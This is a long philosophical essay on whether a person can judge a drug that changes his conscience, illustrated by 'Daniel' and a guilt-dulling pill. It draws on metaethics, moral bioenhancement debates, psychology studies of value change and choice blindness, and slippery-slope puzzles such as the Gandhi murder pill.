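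### Moral judgements as attitudes

Simon Blackburn thinks that when people call breaking promises wrong, they are expressing disapproval of it rather than describing a moral fact. This differs from naive relativism because a man who says that lying is wrong isn't reporting that he disapproves of lying, any more than a man who says "ouch" is reporting that he is in pain. The first man can also say that lying would still be wrong if he stopped minding it. On Blackburn's account, he is then expressing his current disapproval of lying, even in a situation where he would no longer mind it.

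Before he takes the pill, Daniel can condemn the man he is about to become, and his later contentment won't prove him wrong. Afterwards, he can sincerely say that he used to make too much of a small thing. Most of us would probably say that he has become a worse brother. That judgment expresses our own attitudes, but Blackburn doesn't think this should embarrass us, because everyone judges from some point of view.

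He also says that doubting one of my moral opinions is roughly worrying that I would change my mind if my outlook improved. Andy Egan objects that some of my opinions might survive everything I would count as an improvement. I could then make no sense of the idea that those opinions are mistaken, though I could easily think that other people's equally settled opinions are.

Both pills could put people in this position. If Daniel has come to see improvement as growing a thicker skin, every change he considers an improvement will seem to him to confirm that he was right to stop feeling guilty. The man on the other pill may see improvement as becoming ever more scrupulous, and he will be just as secure in his view.

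### Whether anyone could tell

Even if philosophers settled what makes a changed conscience better or worse, Daniel might still not know whether his pill meets that standard. If realists are right, he may be unable to perceive the truth, just as a man who has lost his sense of smell can't tell whether milk is off. If Street is right, he has to work out what follows from his values, using judgement the pill may have affected. Rosati notes that we may be unable to use the ideal advisor's standard when we choose, and on Blackburn's view Daniel must look for improvements to his outlook from within it.

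Crutchfield (2016), in *The Epistemology of Moral Bioenhancement*, examines what people could know about such a change while undergoing it. He considers a compulsory public programme, perhaps a chemical in the water supply, meant to help with problems such as climate change. He assumes too few people would volunteer.

Suppose the chemical changes people's moral beliefs directly. A woman notices that she used to think it was fine to eat beef every day, that she now thinks it is wrong, and that she has learned nothing new about beef. She therefore has no justification for her new belief, and Crutchfield expects she will rarely act on it. He calls this the reflection problem, and it arises even if she doesn't know about the chemical.

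The programme could avoid the problem by changing her moral intuitions as well. If intuitions count as evidence, as seeing a red square is evidence that one is there, she would then have evidence that eating beef is wrong. But if she knows about the programme, she knows that her new intuition is artificial. Crutchfield compares her to a person who knows he is hallucinating. Such a person shouldn't trust what he sees, even if it happens to be accurate.

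She also has reason to distrust whoever runs the programme. People accept fluoride in their water because they think dentists know about teeth, but most people in democratic societies don't believe in moral experts. Crutchfield thinks this distrust would spread even if the chemical changed only motives. A smoker who knows about addiction can say that his morning craving isn't really him. A man who suddenly wants to give up meat could say the same of that desire, blaming the chemical, and he might begin to doubt that he ought to give up meat.

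Crutchfield concludes that the programme can be effective only if it is secret. He thinks large enough benefits would make its harm to autonomy irrelevant, but he doesn't claim to have shown that a secret programme would be right.

His conclusion depends on the assumption that people seldom act on moral beliefs they can't justify, which he admits may be controversial. For example, people who know they are irritable because they skipped lunch still snap at their children. The comparison with hallucination also overlooks artificial changes to perception that people have good reason to trust. A short-sighted woman knows that her glasses change what she sees, but she rightly trusts them because she can walk up to a road sign and check. A drug that lifted a depression might similarly improve someone's moral perception. But Daniel has no comparable way to check how much guilt the broken promise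 deserves.

Secrecy doesn't improve anyone's judgement either, because it works by hiding a fact that would make people doubt their new beliefs. If the people in charge chose the wrong beliefs, the public would lose one of its best chances of finding out.

Crutchfield's argument also affects users of the two pills differently. A careless man who has taken the pill that strengthens guilt can tell himself that his guilt about his sister comes only from the pill, and go back to ignoring her. Daniel has just as much reason to dismiss his calm as the pill's effect, but a man who feels calm is less likely to look for reasons to feel uneasy.

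Harris Wiseman thinks it is a mistake to evaluate moral enhancement as a whole, because the term covers a mixture of things, some desirable, some disturbing and some merely dull. He would instead assess each treatment in its context. That seems sensible for Daniel, since it is easier to answer whether a low dose would help him phone his brother than whether weakening guilt is an enhancement. Robert Sparrow, replying in *Moral bioenhancement worthy of the name*, agrees that context matters but sees no gain in treating the milder cases as moral enhancement, since philosophers already discuss them as questions about paternalism or about what counts as normal in medicine. Even if we look closely at the context, we still need a standard to explain why Daniel phoning his brother is a better result than a good night's sleep.

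### The search for agreed ground

Finding improvements that everybody accepts might avoid these disputes, but writers disagree about whether that is possible. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and found a group of arguments on this question. Writers on both sides had used almost every argument in the review.

The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress think that all morally serious people share a common morality, which includes rules against killing, stealing and breaking promises. By this standard, a pill that made Daniel break every promise would clearly make him worse. But the shared rules don't specify how guilty he should feel after breaking one. They are most useful for identifying terrible people, so they are less helpful to most people who wonder about changing their conscience.

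Agreement about which traits are good is no easier to use. Almost everyone approves of altruism, but a suicide bomber may be altruistic towards the people he thinks he is fighting for.

Norbert Paulo proposes strengthening perspective-taking, the ability to see a situation as someone else sees it, so that people are better informed when they make moral decisions. Supporters of very different moral theories have reason to value this ability, and he thinks it almost always helps. It would help a man with crushing scruples, who might realise that his brother forgave him weeks ago. It would do less for Daniel on the guilt drug. He may understand exactly how let down his brother feels, as a good confidence trickster understands his victims, and still go to the concert.

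Methods of improving perspective-taking can raise objections of their own. According to *The moral permissibility of perspective-taking interventions*, schools increasingly use exercises designed to promote it, and these are sometimes neither transparent nor easy to resist. The paper still defends one such exercise as permissible.

Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, looks for agreement about methods instead of results. He calls an enhancement direct if it is designed to give people the beliefs, motives or behaviour that the enhancer thinks are right, and indirect if it is designed to make people more reliable at reaching the right answers, without assuming what those answers are. He recommends helping people to reason well and to overcome akrasia (acting against one's own judgement). He claims only that these changes tend to make people better, and suggests that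 one of the best ways to improve people may be to make them better philosophers.

His approach at first gives a clear verdict that the guilt drug has made Daniel more akratic, meaning more prone to act against his own judgment. He can reason as well as ever and still thinks he ought to help with the move, but he is now more likely to go to the concert. The other pill would help a man who believes in keeping promises but keeps breaking them.

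But a person can stop acting against his judgement by changing either what he does or what he thinks. If Daniel comes to believe that promises don't matter, his judgement and conduct will match again, and a test for akrasia won't detect a problem. Overcoming akrasia can even be a change for the worse, since it would have led Huckleberry Finn to turn Jim in.

Better reasoning should help with bad judgements, and this is the strongest part of Schaefer's proposal. A person who reasons well can notice himself making excuses he wouldn't accept from his brother. But people reason from what seems important to them, so a man who thinks broken promises are trivial can reason flawlessly about how to spend his Saturday and still break a promise. Crutchfield adds that improving someone's reasoning would avoid the reflection problem, but people who knew about a compulsory programme could still distrust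 its results.

### Repairing the boat at sea

None of these proposals gives Daniel a standpoint outside all his own attitudes, but he may not need one. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can't start over in dry dock, but they can replace any plank while standing on the others.

People often revise a moral view by checking it against their other beliefs. Clara changed her mind about honesty by relying on other things she believed about deceiving people. The woman who left her strict church can ask whether her guilt about working on Sundays fits anything else she believes, decide that it doesn't, and wait for it to fade. She can do this without first proving that the rest of her morality is sound.

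Daniel can do something similar if the pill affects only guilt. He still believes he should keep his promises, feels for his brother and listens to his wife. If he breaks three promises in a month and his wife is horrified, he has reason to think the dose is too high, even though he feels no guilt about breaking them.

Suppose Daniel has five ways of noticing that he has treated someone badly: guilt, sympathy, his belief in keeping promises, his wife's opinion and a habit of thinking things over. If each independently has a 30% chance of alerting him to a given mistake, then his chance of noticing it with n of them working is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

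| Ways of noticing that still work | Chance that he notices the mistake |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

Losing guilt alone would do Daniel little harm, but a drug that dulled his feelings generally might also take away his sympathy and his belief in promises, which would do him a great deal of harm. The five are also unlikely to be independent. If Daniel thinks things over mainly because guilt prompts him to, and listens to his wife mainly because he hates to disappoint her, then a pill that weakened only guilt could take away three of the five.

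The sailors run into trouble when so many planks give way at once that they have nowhere to stand. The same happens to Daniel if the drug changes both his guilt and whatever he would use to decide that he has too little of it. He could still revise his views, and they might fit together very well, but he would be fitting them to what the drug had left him with. Street's Caligula shows that a consistent outlook can be a bad one.

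A single strong change can be enough to make a person distrust the abilities that might correct it. A man on a high dose of the guilt-strengthening pill can still sympathize and reason, but the pill makes him feel guilty about trusting these abilities. When his sister tells him that he is being too hard on himself, he takes her reassurance as a kindness he doesn't deserve. He dismisses his own arguments for being easier on himself as excuses.

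## How well people foresee and notice changes in their values

Whichever standard Daniel uses to judge the pill, he has to know what it changes. Before taking it, he has to predict what he will care about in a month, and afterwards he has to notice how he has changed. Psychologists have tested both skills, mostly in people whose values were changing in the ordinary way. They have also studied how people explain a change once they know about it.

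### Predicting the next ten years

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). Some, the reporters, said how they had changed over the past ten years, usually by filling in a questionnaire as they would have done a decade earlier. Others, the predictors, did the same for the decade ahead. The researchers then compared predictors with reporters ten years older. If 30-year-olds can foresee their thirties, the change they predict should on average match the change that 40-year-olds remember.

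Quoidbach and colleagues asked 2,717 people to rate the importance of ten values, including hedonism, success and security. People expected their values to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered theirs changing over the past ten. The gap was smaller among older people but remained among those over 50. The researchers found similar gaps for personality, with 7,519 people, and for preferences such as favourite foods and best friends, with 7,130. In their description, people think they have changed a lot but have now become who they will be for the rest of their lives.

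Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had compared predictions with memories without following anyone to see how much they changed. The same gap would appear if people predicted their future changes accurately but exaggerated their past ones, perhaps because they enjoy thinking they have become wiser.

The researchers had anticipated this and used data from MIDUS, a long-running survey of American adults, which had measured the personalities of 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely two sets of answers agreed, with a higher number meaning less change. Agreement was 0.52 between the two MIDUS tests, 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted ones. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. However, MIDUS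 used a different personality questionnaire, and the researchers made no such check for values. Their best evidence against faulty memory is the question about best friends, since few people misremember who their best friend was.

Jarrett also pointed out that people may know they will change without knowing in which direction. Suppose Daniel rates the importance of honesty at 6, and in ten years his rating is equally likely to be 4 or 8. His most sensible single prediction is 6, the same as now. His rating will change by two points either way, and researchers who measure only the size of the change will conclude that he foresaw none of it.

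To deal with this, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" or expected to change. The predictors still expected less change than the others reported. This answers part of the objection, but the question is too vague to show whether people foresee changes in particular values.

In the last experiment, some of the 170 participants said what they would pay to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time. Others said what they would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play in the coming week. The first group offered 61% more. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay because they expect their tastes to last. But as Jarrett says, the second group knew things about their old favourites that the first group couldn't know about their current ones. People in the second group may have already seen the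 band several times, or hated its later albums.

### The argument over life satisfaction

To settle whether people underestimate change, researchers need to compare people's predictions with what they later report. The MIDUS survey made this possible for life satisfaction. Participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years, and the same people were surveyed again about nine years later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, concluded from these answers that most people had either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and concluded that people systematically expect too little change.

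The same answers can show that people expect too much change and that they expect too little. Imagine two women who each expect to be one point more satisfied in ten years. One ends up three points higher and the other three points lower. Their average satisfaction hasn't changed, so on average they expected too much change. But each woman's own satisfaction moved by three points, so individually they expected too little. Quoidbach and colleagues compare people to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly varies although every lift is moving. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, reply that it also matters whether a lift is going up or down.

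They give these figures for 2,390 people, ignoring the direction of change.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average change people predicted | 0.82 points |
| Average change that happened | 0.97 points |
| People who expected too little change | 36% |
| People who were accurate | 38% |
| People who expected too much change | 26% |

On average, people underestimated change by only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and nearly two-thirds did not underestimate it. When Busseri and Harris took the direction of change into account, they found that people in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, while people in their seventies expected too much decline.

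This makes the original claim look too sweeping, at least for life satisfaction. But life satisfaction isn't a value. A man may become much less satisfied after a divorce and still care about the same things. His satisfaction ratings can't show whether he would have foreseen a change in what he cares about.

### Foreseeing improvement but not decline

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 American college students over a year and 203 graduating students over the four months around graduation. At the start, the students rated their personality and the importance of ten values, and predicted their future ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first ratings. The graduating students also took a factual quiz both times, so the researchers could check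 one kind of change without relying on self-ratings.

The researchers compared what each person predicted, what happened and what the person remembered. They measured the differences with Cohen's *d*, which expresses a gap between averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison, ignoring the direction of change | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
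| Predicted change against actual change | −0.72 |
| Remembered change against actual change | −0.51 |
| Predicted change against remembered change | −0.18 |

The students underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed, whereas Jarrett had worried that people exaggerate their past changes. If people remember less change than occurred, comparing predictions with memories, as the 2013 research did, hides most of the error in the predictions, because both are too low.

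The students were particularly bad at foreseeing decline. The next table gives the results for personality in the year-long study, where students rated themselves from 0 to 100.

| What happened over the year | Average change predicted | Average actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 students declined | +3.6 | −12.3 | 15.9 |
| 77 students improved | +7.7 | +13.1 | 5.3 |

People who got worse had, on average, expected to improve. The researchers found the same imbalance for values and for the quiz, but didn't find it consistently in memory. Averaged over both studies, people remembered about as much overall improvement as had happened.

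To decide which changes counted as improvements or declines, the researchers asked 100 other people how pleased they would be if each trait or value became stronger or weaker. They welcomed increases in nearly all of them, so a student who came to care more about power counted as having improved. In the four-month study, the researchers also asked the students which changes were improvements, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

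The table shows that few people expect to decline much, although about half of these students did decline. If nearly everyone predicts a modest improvement, the predictions of people who get worse are bound to be further off than those of people who get better. The large error among those who declined therefore doesn't show that they were unusually bad at predicting how they would change.

Some of the underestimation may also come from how the researchers measured change. A student who sets a slider at 62 one December and at 70 the next may have changed, or may just have placed it slightly differently. Such random variation makes actual change look larger but needn't affect predictions, which people make with their present answers fresh in mind. The researchers used a short personality test and a longer one. The longer test gave steadier results when other people took it twice in two weeks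 (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.80), and it was the only measure that didn't show the general pattern of underestimation. This is consistent with random variation accounting for part of the −0.72. The failure to foresee decline is harder to explain this way, because it also appeared on the longer test.

If Daniel predicts as these students did, he will find it easier to imagine the pill's possible benefits, such as sleeping better and being calmer at dinner, than to imagine becoming someone who forgets his brother's birthday and doesn't mind.

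### Projection bias

In 2003, the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin described projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how much their future preferences will resemble their present ones. For example, a hungry shopper buys too much food because he finds it hard to imagine being full.

A simple way to write the bias is

predicted value = (1 − α) × actual later value + α × present value,

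where α runs from 0, for someone who predicts perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes his preferences won't change at all.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, Daniel values taking the pill at 2 now and would value it at 9 afterwards, while he values refusing at 8 at both times. If he decides to go by his later values but α is 0.5, he predicts that he will value having taken the pill at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. That is less than 8, so he refuses, although by his own rule he ought to take it. He will take it only if α is below 1/7.

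This is the same threshold as in Pettigrew's weighted sum, where Daniel takes the pill only if his present self has a weight below 1/7. The formulas have the same form, so someone who sincerely tries to defer to his later self, but has projection bias, behaves as if he had given weight to his present self's values. If Daniel's present conscience is sound, the bias helps preserve it, but it equally helps preserve the conscience of the callous man, who can't imagine ever being glad to feel guilty.

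### Accepting a reversed opinion

Noticing a change in one's values after it has happened can also be hard, even though it requires no prediction. People have to compare what they think now with what they used to think, and they can be surprisingly bad at remembering their earlier views.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a conjuring trick. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The survey came on a clipboard, with a slip of paper lightly glued over part of the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to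 a patch of stronger glue and came off. This exposed the same statements, but with some reversed in meaning.

The experimenters asked each person to turn back to earlier answers, read three of them aloud and explain them. Two of the three statements were now reversed. If a woman had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail, her answer now showed strong agreement that it should be permitted to.

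People let just over half of the reversals stand, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three independent judges, who read transcripts without knowing the original answers, all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who noticed something wrong usually assumed they had misread the question.

Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching the reversals. They were more likely to correct a reversed answer if their original answer to that statement was closer to either end of the scale, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends. It is uncertain whether stronger feelings about the statement explain this pattern, because a reversal turned a 1 into a 9 but a 4 only into a 6, and the larger changes may have been easier to notice.

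The experimenters tried to account for people who noticed a reversal but were too polite to say so. They tried to make corrections easy, since anyone can tick the wrong box. They also asked increasingly pointed questions afterwards and counted a reversal as noticed if the person claimed to have felt that something was wrong. Most people were not undecided, either. The experimenters left out answers at the neutral midpoint, and the missed reversals had moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points.

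The experimenters altered the survey, not people's values, so their results don't show that people fail to notice when their values change. The woman with the e-mail question hadn't changed her mind about surveillance before she turned the page. She failed to notice that a record of her opinion was false. Daniel, by contrast, would have changed after taking the pill, though his old diary would still accurately record his earlier values.

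The experiment suggests that people can't rely on remembering what they thought, even a few minutes earlier. It also casts doubt on whether they would sense that a stated view wasn't their own, as many of us would expect. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them. About half the time, the statements apparently didn't feel wrong enough for participants to object.

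### Whether accepted reversals last

Other researchers have used similar tricks, with mixed results. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly altered people's answers during a Swedish general election, on issues that divided the two main coalitions. People caught no more than 22% of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily.

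Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a version in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Unlike the Swedish researchers, they found no change in how people meant to vote. People were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. They seem to have registered something, though not strongly enough to object.

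In the earlier Swedish experiments, the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so nobody could tell whether people would have kept the opinions they had been led to adopt. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before revealing it. They gave 140 people at a Swedish university a political survey on a tablet, which moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out their altered answers, while the others also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations.

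The researchers asked everyone about the same issues again after a few minutes and after about a week. Both groups' opinions had shifted by the first follow-up and were still shifted at the second. The shift was considerably larger among people who had explained the answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people more involved in politics did not.

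Unlike in the park experiment, people's opinions did change here. They had no new evidence about schools or the environment, but they were mistaken about their own opinion and made up reasons for the one they thought they held, which psychologists call confabulation. The reasons seemed genuine to them, and giving those reasons apparently helped to create the opinion.

Daniel could do this to himself without a trick. If his wife asks why he didn't go to help with the move, he may say that his brother could easily have hired someone, and saying so may leave him a little more convinced of it. If the pill has made him feel calm about breaking the promise, each explanation he gives for his calm could strengthen it.

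However, he might be harder to sway than the participants. The issues were specific policies, such as whether the state should take over running schools, and people may be more committed to their view of whether promises matter. A week is also a short time. Strandberg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that gave people false feedback about which faces they preferred, and its effect had vanished after a week.

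### Answers that change by themselves

People also contradict themselves when nobody is tricking them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

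People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and less consistent when some considerations favoured each.

This gives an idea of how much moral judgements vary when nothing much has happened. If someone departs from his usual answer with probability q each time, independently, then two of his answers to the same question will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 11% when q is 6%, and 32% when q is 20%. At the higher rate, nearly a third of before-and-after comparisons on a hard question would show a "change" in someone whose values had stayed the same.

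Suppose Daniel answers 20 hard questions about promises before taking the pill and again a month later, and six of his answers differ. Noise alone would produce about six changes, but it should be equally likely to move an answer in either direction. If all six had moved towards excusing himself, the chance of that happening through noise would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, and he would have good reason to think that something other than noise had changed his answers.

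He still wouldn't know whether the shift was an improvement. Keswani and colleagues had the same difficulty with some of their participants, who relied more and more on the one or two features they cared about most. These people may have been getting tired and taking short cuts, or they may have been working out what mattered to them. Both would produce the same choices, so the researchers conclude that we also need people's reasons to tell the two explanations apart. That is sensible, though given Strandberg's experiments we can't simply take those reasons at face value.

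The choices were also hypothetical, and none of the more than 1,400 participants were doctors. Those who came back several times and passed the attention checks may be more careful than average. If so, other people's answers would vary even more.

### Good changes and the true self

In 2014, Newman, Bloom and Knobe published experiments on how people judge whether a change in someone reflects who that person really is. In the first experiment, 130 participants read short descriptions of people who had changed for the better or for the worse, for example by starting or ceasing to be a good parent. The participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, meaning the deepest part of who they are, or from a surface self made up of things learned from society or other people. They attributed changes for the better to the true self more often than changes for the worse.

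Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of these experiments with 803 Americans after reviewers had approved their plan. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how true the changed person was being to their deepest self. Morally good changes scored 6.81 on average, bad ones 5.23, and changes with no moral significance, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs, 5.74. The good version scored higher than the bad one for all eight moral changes.

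The second experiment used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently, such as becoming religious or starting to care about global warming.

| Who judged the changes | Changes towards liberal views | Changes towards conservative views |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups read the same descriptions, and each was more inclined to see the person's true self emerging when the person moved towards that group's values. People seem to decide whether a change reveals who someone is partly by judging whether the change is good.

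If people judge their own changes in the same way, Daniel would see the pill differently before and after taking it. Beforehand he disapproves of caring less about promises, so he would say the pill would turn him into someone else. Afterwards he approves, so he might say that the real Daniel had always been easy-going and that his parents had drilled the guilt into him. The man on the pill that strengthens guilt could say the opposite, that he had always been decent underneath and his cheerfulness had been an act. Both men would feel that they had discovered themselves, but this feeling would add little to the evidence their approval provides, because it would come from the same altered values.

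The bias is only a tendency. Even bad changes scored slightly above the middle of the scale, and when people had to choose, they attributed just over half of them to the true self. Lee and Feldman's participants were also judging a stranger they had to imagine as different from themselves in almost every way, and some found the abrupt changes in the stories confusing.

We have only indirect evidence that people do the same with their own changes. When Lee and Feldman asked directly, participants rated the goodness of their own true self at 83 out of 100, compared with 72 for the average person's. People who rate their true self so highly should find it easy to believe that a welcome change came from it. But the experiment did not involve any change in the participants, whether from a drug or anything else.

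### Which findings apply to a drug

The findings about unstable answers and poor memory for past opinions apply most directly to Daniel, because he would have to report his current opinions and remember his old ones whatever had changed him. Nothing about the guilt drug suggests it would make his answers steadier or his memory better. After taking it, he should give little weight to a single lenient answer or to a feeling that he has always thought this way.

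The finding that people underestimate how much they have changed applies less clearly to Daniel. Molouki's students had no reason to look for a change, but Daniel knows when he took the pill and what it was supposed to do, so he may notice more than they did. He may even overestimate the change, like a volunteer who expects psilocybin to make him kinder and then reports that it has. The students are more like a woman who takes blood pressure tablets without knowing that they might affect how guilty she feels.

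The evidence on foresight is only suggestive. People predicting the next ten years of their lives have to allow for jobs, illnesses and divorces, whereas Daniel would know from a leaflet that he will feel less guilt, so he would largely avoid Jarrett's problem of not knowing the direction of change. But he wouldn't learn from the leaflet what he will do with his Saturdays. He could easily overlook a decline there, as the students did, though no one has tested this with a drug. The true-self findings are also only suggestive, because they come from judgements of strangers.

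None of these experiments altered the conscience people use to judge themselves. People with working consciences missed half of the reversals in a survey, and Daniel may miss more with a weakened one. If participants in the Argentine experiment lost confidence because they faintly sensed that something was wrong, a drug that dulls uneasy feelings might dull that sense too. But a man with overwhelming scruples may be too ashamed to open his old diary, and a small dose might let him read it properly for the first time.

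## Change in small steps and commitments made in advance

A weak drug is harder to notice than a strong one, and someone who takes it repeatedly may never face a choice that looks important. Daniel would probably think hard before taking the guilt drug as a single strong pill, but he might think much less about the first of a hundred weak ones.

### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

*Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010) gives one version of a thought experiment popular on LessWrong. Gandhi is offered a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him and leave his other values alone. He refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to do things he now rejects.

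The entry *preference stability* shows that Gandhi's reasoning depends on knowing what the pill does and judging its effects by the values he has now. He can predict that he would kill people after taking it, and he counts those deaths as bad, although the later Gandhi wouldn't. If someone had labelled the pill as a headache tablet, he would swallow it. If he decided by how content his later self would be, as some ways of weighing present and later selves allow, he might swallow it knowingly.

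Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires people to protect their goals in this way. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), a paper about AI, argues that it doesn't, because someone who has dropped a goal no longer needs the means to it, so dropping it is at no point a mistake by his own goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, also about AI, finds that rational choice is biased towards keeping one's desires, even if those desires were picked at random.

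The fact that taking a pill is an act seems enough to explain Gandhi's case. When he chooses whether to swallow it, he still wants nobody to be murdered, and swallowing it is a poor way to achieve that. The argument about timing fits better when a goal fades without the person doing anything, as the newly rich man's concern for the poor did.

Gandhi's reasoning can also protect an outlook that most of us would want to change. In erratio's other example, Charlie is very depressed and certain that life is meaningless. He refuses a pill that would cure him permanently because he doesn't want a future self deluded enough to think everything is fine. One reader suggests appealing to something else Charlie may care about, such as the family his depression is hurting. That could persuade him by his present values, but only if he does care about something like that.

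### One per cent at a time

Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, even for a million dollars. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines offering him that sum to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. Gandhi would still be extremely gentle, and he could give the money to a charity that saves lives, so he accepts. After each pill, he gets the same offer.

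On reflection, the original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, because 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of remaining a pacifist. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, and he thinks 90% would be fine. If every Gandhi accepts a successor five percentage points less reluctant to murder than himself, then after twenty steps he has $100 million and no reluctance left.

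Each step might instead remove 5% of whatever reluctance remains, which leaves him with 0.95ⁿ of it after n steps.

| Steps taken | Reluctance left if each step removes five points | Reluctance left if each step removes 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 14 | 30% | 49% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

In the last column his reluctance never reaches zero, but it falls below half at the fourteenth step (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), which may be low enough to do harm. In the rough numbers used earlier for Daniel, hearing the concert counted +5 and letting his brother down counted −8. If each weak dose removed 5% of his remaining guilt, the 8 would shrink to about 5.04 after nine doses and 4.79 after ten, so he would go to the concert after the tenth. That dose would remove only about 0.25, less than any dose before it, and would not have changed his plans without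 the other nine, though he might blame it for the change.

No single step looks like the mistake, because a slightly different Gandhi judges each one. Gandhi at 100% accepts a move to 95% but would refuse a move to 90%. Once he is at 95%, he accepts 90%, and so reaches a level the original Gandhi would have refused. Each of the twenty decisions is consistent with the values he held when he made it. To find the mistake, we would have to check the decisions against the original Gandhi's values, which he no longer holds by the end.

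### The self-torturer

This resembles the puzzle of vague boundaries. Losing one hair never makes a man bald, but losing enough hairs does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's version of the puzzle, which is about choice. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. But the highest settings cause agony that no amount of money would make up for.

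Like Gandhi, the self-torturer ruins himself in steps that each seem worth taking, but his preferences never change. Tenenbaum and Raffman note in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that someone in unbearable pain would gladly return all the money, and even pay extra, to be back at the start. The self-torturer knows from his pain that he has gone too far. Gandhi wouldn't return a dollar once his reluctance to kill was gone, because without it he can't recognize that he has gone too far.

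Tenenbaum and Raffman compare avoiding severe pain to writing a book. No particular morning's work is essential, but a writer who skips every morning will have no book. The self-torturer therefore has to stop at a reasonable setting, which need not be the one correct setting, even though he would prefer one more payment at that moment. This is good advice for someone whose project stays the same, but Gandhi's project is to remain a pacifist, and each pill makes him care less about it.

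Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Arntzenius and McCarthy in which the self-torturer tries the settings many times and describes the pain each time. She might call one setting "slightly painful" on 96.3% of occasions and the next on 96%, which would be evidence of a difference she can't feel in a single comparison. A similar record might show Daniel a decline he hadn't noticed from dose to dose. But he would read it, like his diary, with his newer conscience, so he might not mind the decline, whereas the self-torturer always minds more pain.

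### Looking ahead

Decision theorists have several remedies for people who expect to choose badly later. Most of the discussion is about people who keep some of their concerns over time, and the encyclopedia entry explicitly excludes anyone who has changed too much to do so. A standard case is temptation, as in Pettigrew's example of five minutes on social media.

One remedy is sophisticated choice, which means predicting what you will choose later and taking that into account now. Pettigrew predicts that if he logs on, he will stay for thirty minutes. He would rather have none than thirty, so he doesn't log on. This avoids the outcome he likes least, but it also means he misses the five minutes he wanted most.

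Gandhi should likewise refuse the first pill if he expects each later self to take the next one without thinking ahead. Alexander finds this odd, because Gandhi turns down a nearly free million dollars to avoid becoming a man who would behave almost exactly as he does now.

He can do better if his later selves look ahead too. Suppose each Gandhi wants as much money as he can get without ending up more than five points below his present level, and each can predict what the others will do. It is easiest to start at the bottom:

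- At 5% or below, he takes all the remaining pills, since zero is within five points.
- At 6%, he stops, because one more pill would start a slide to zero and cost him six points.
- Between 7% and 11%, he goes down to 6%, knowing that he will stop there.
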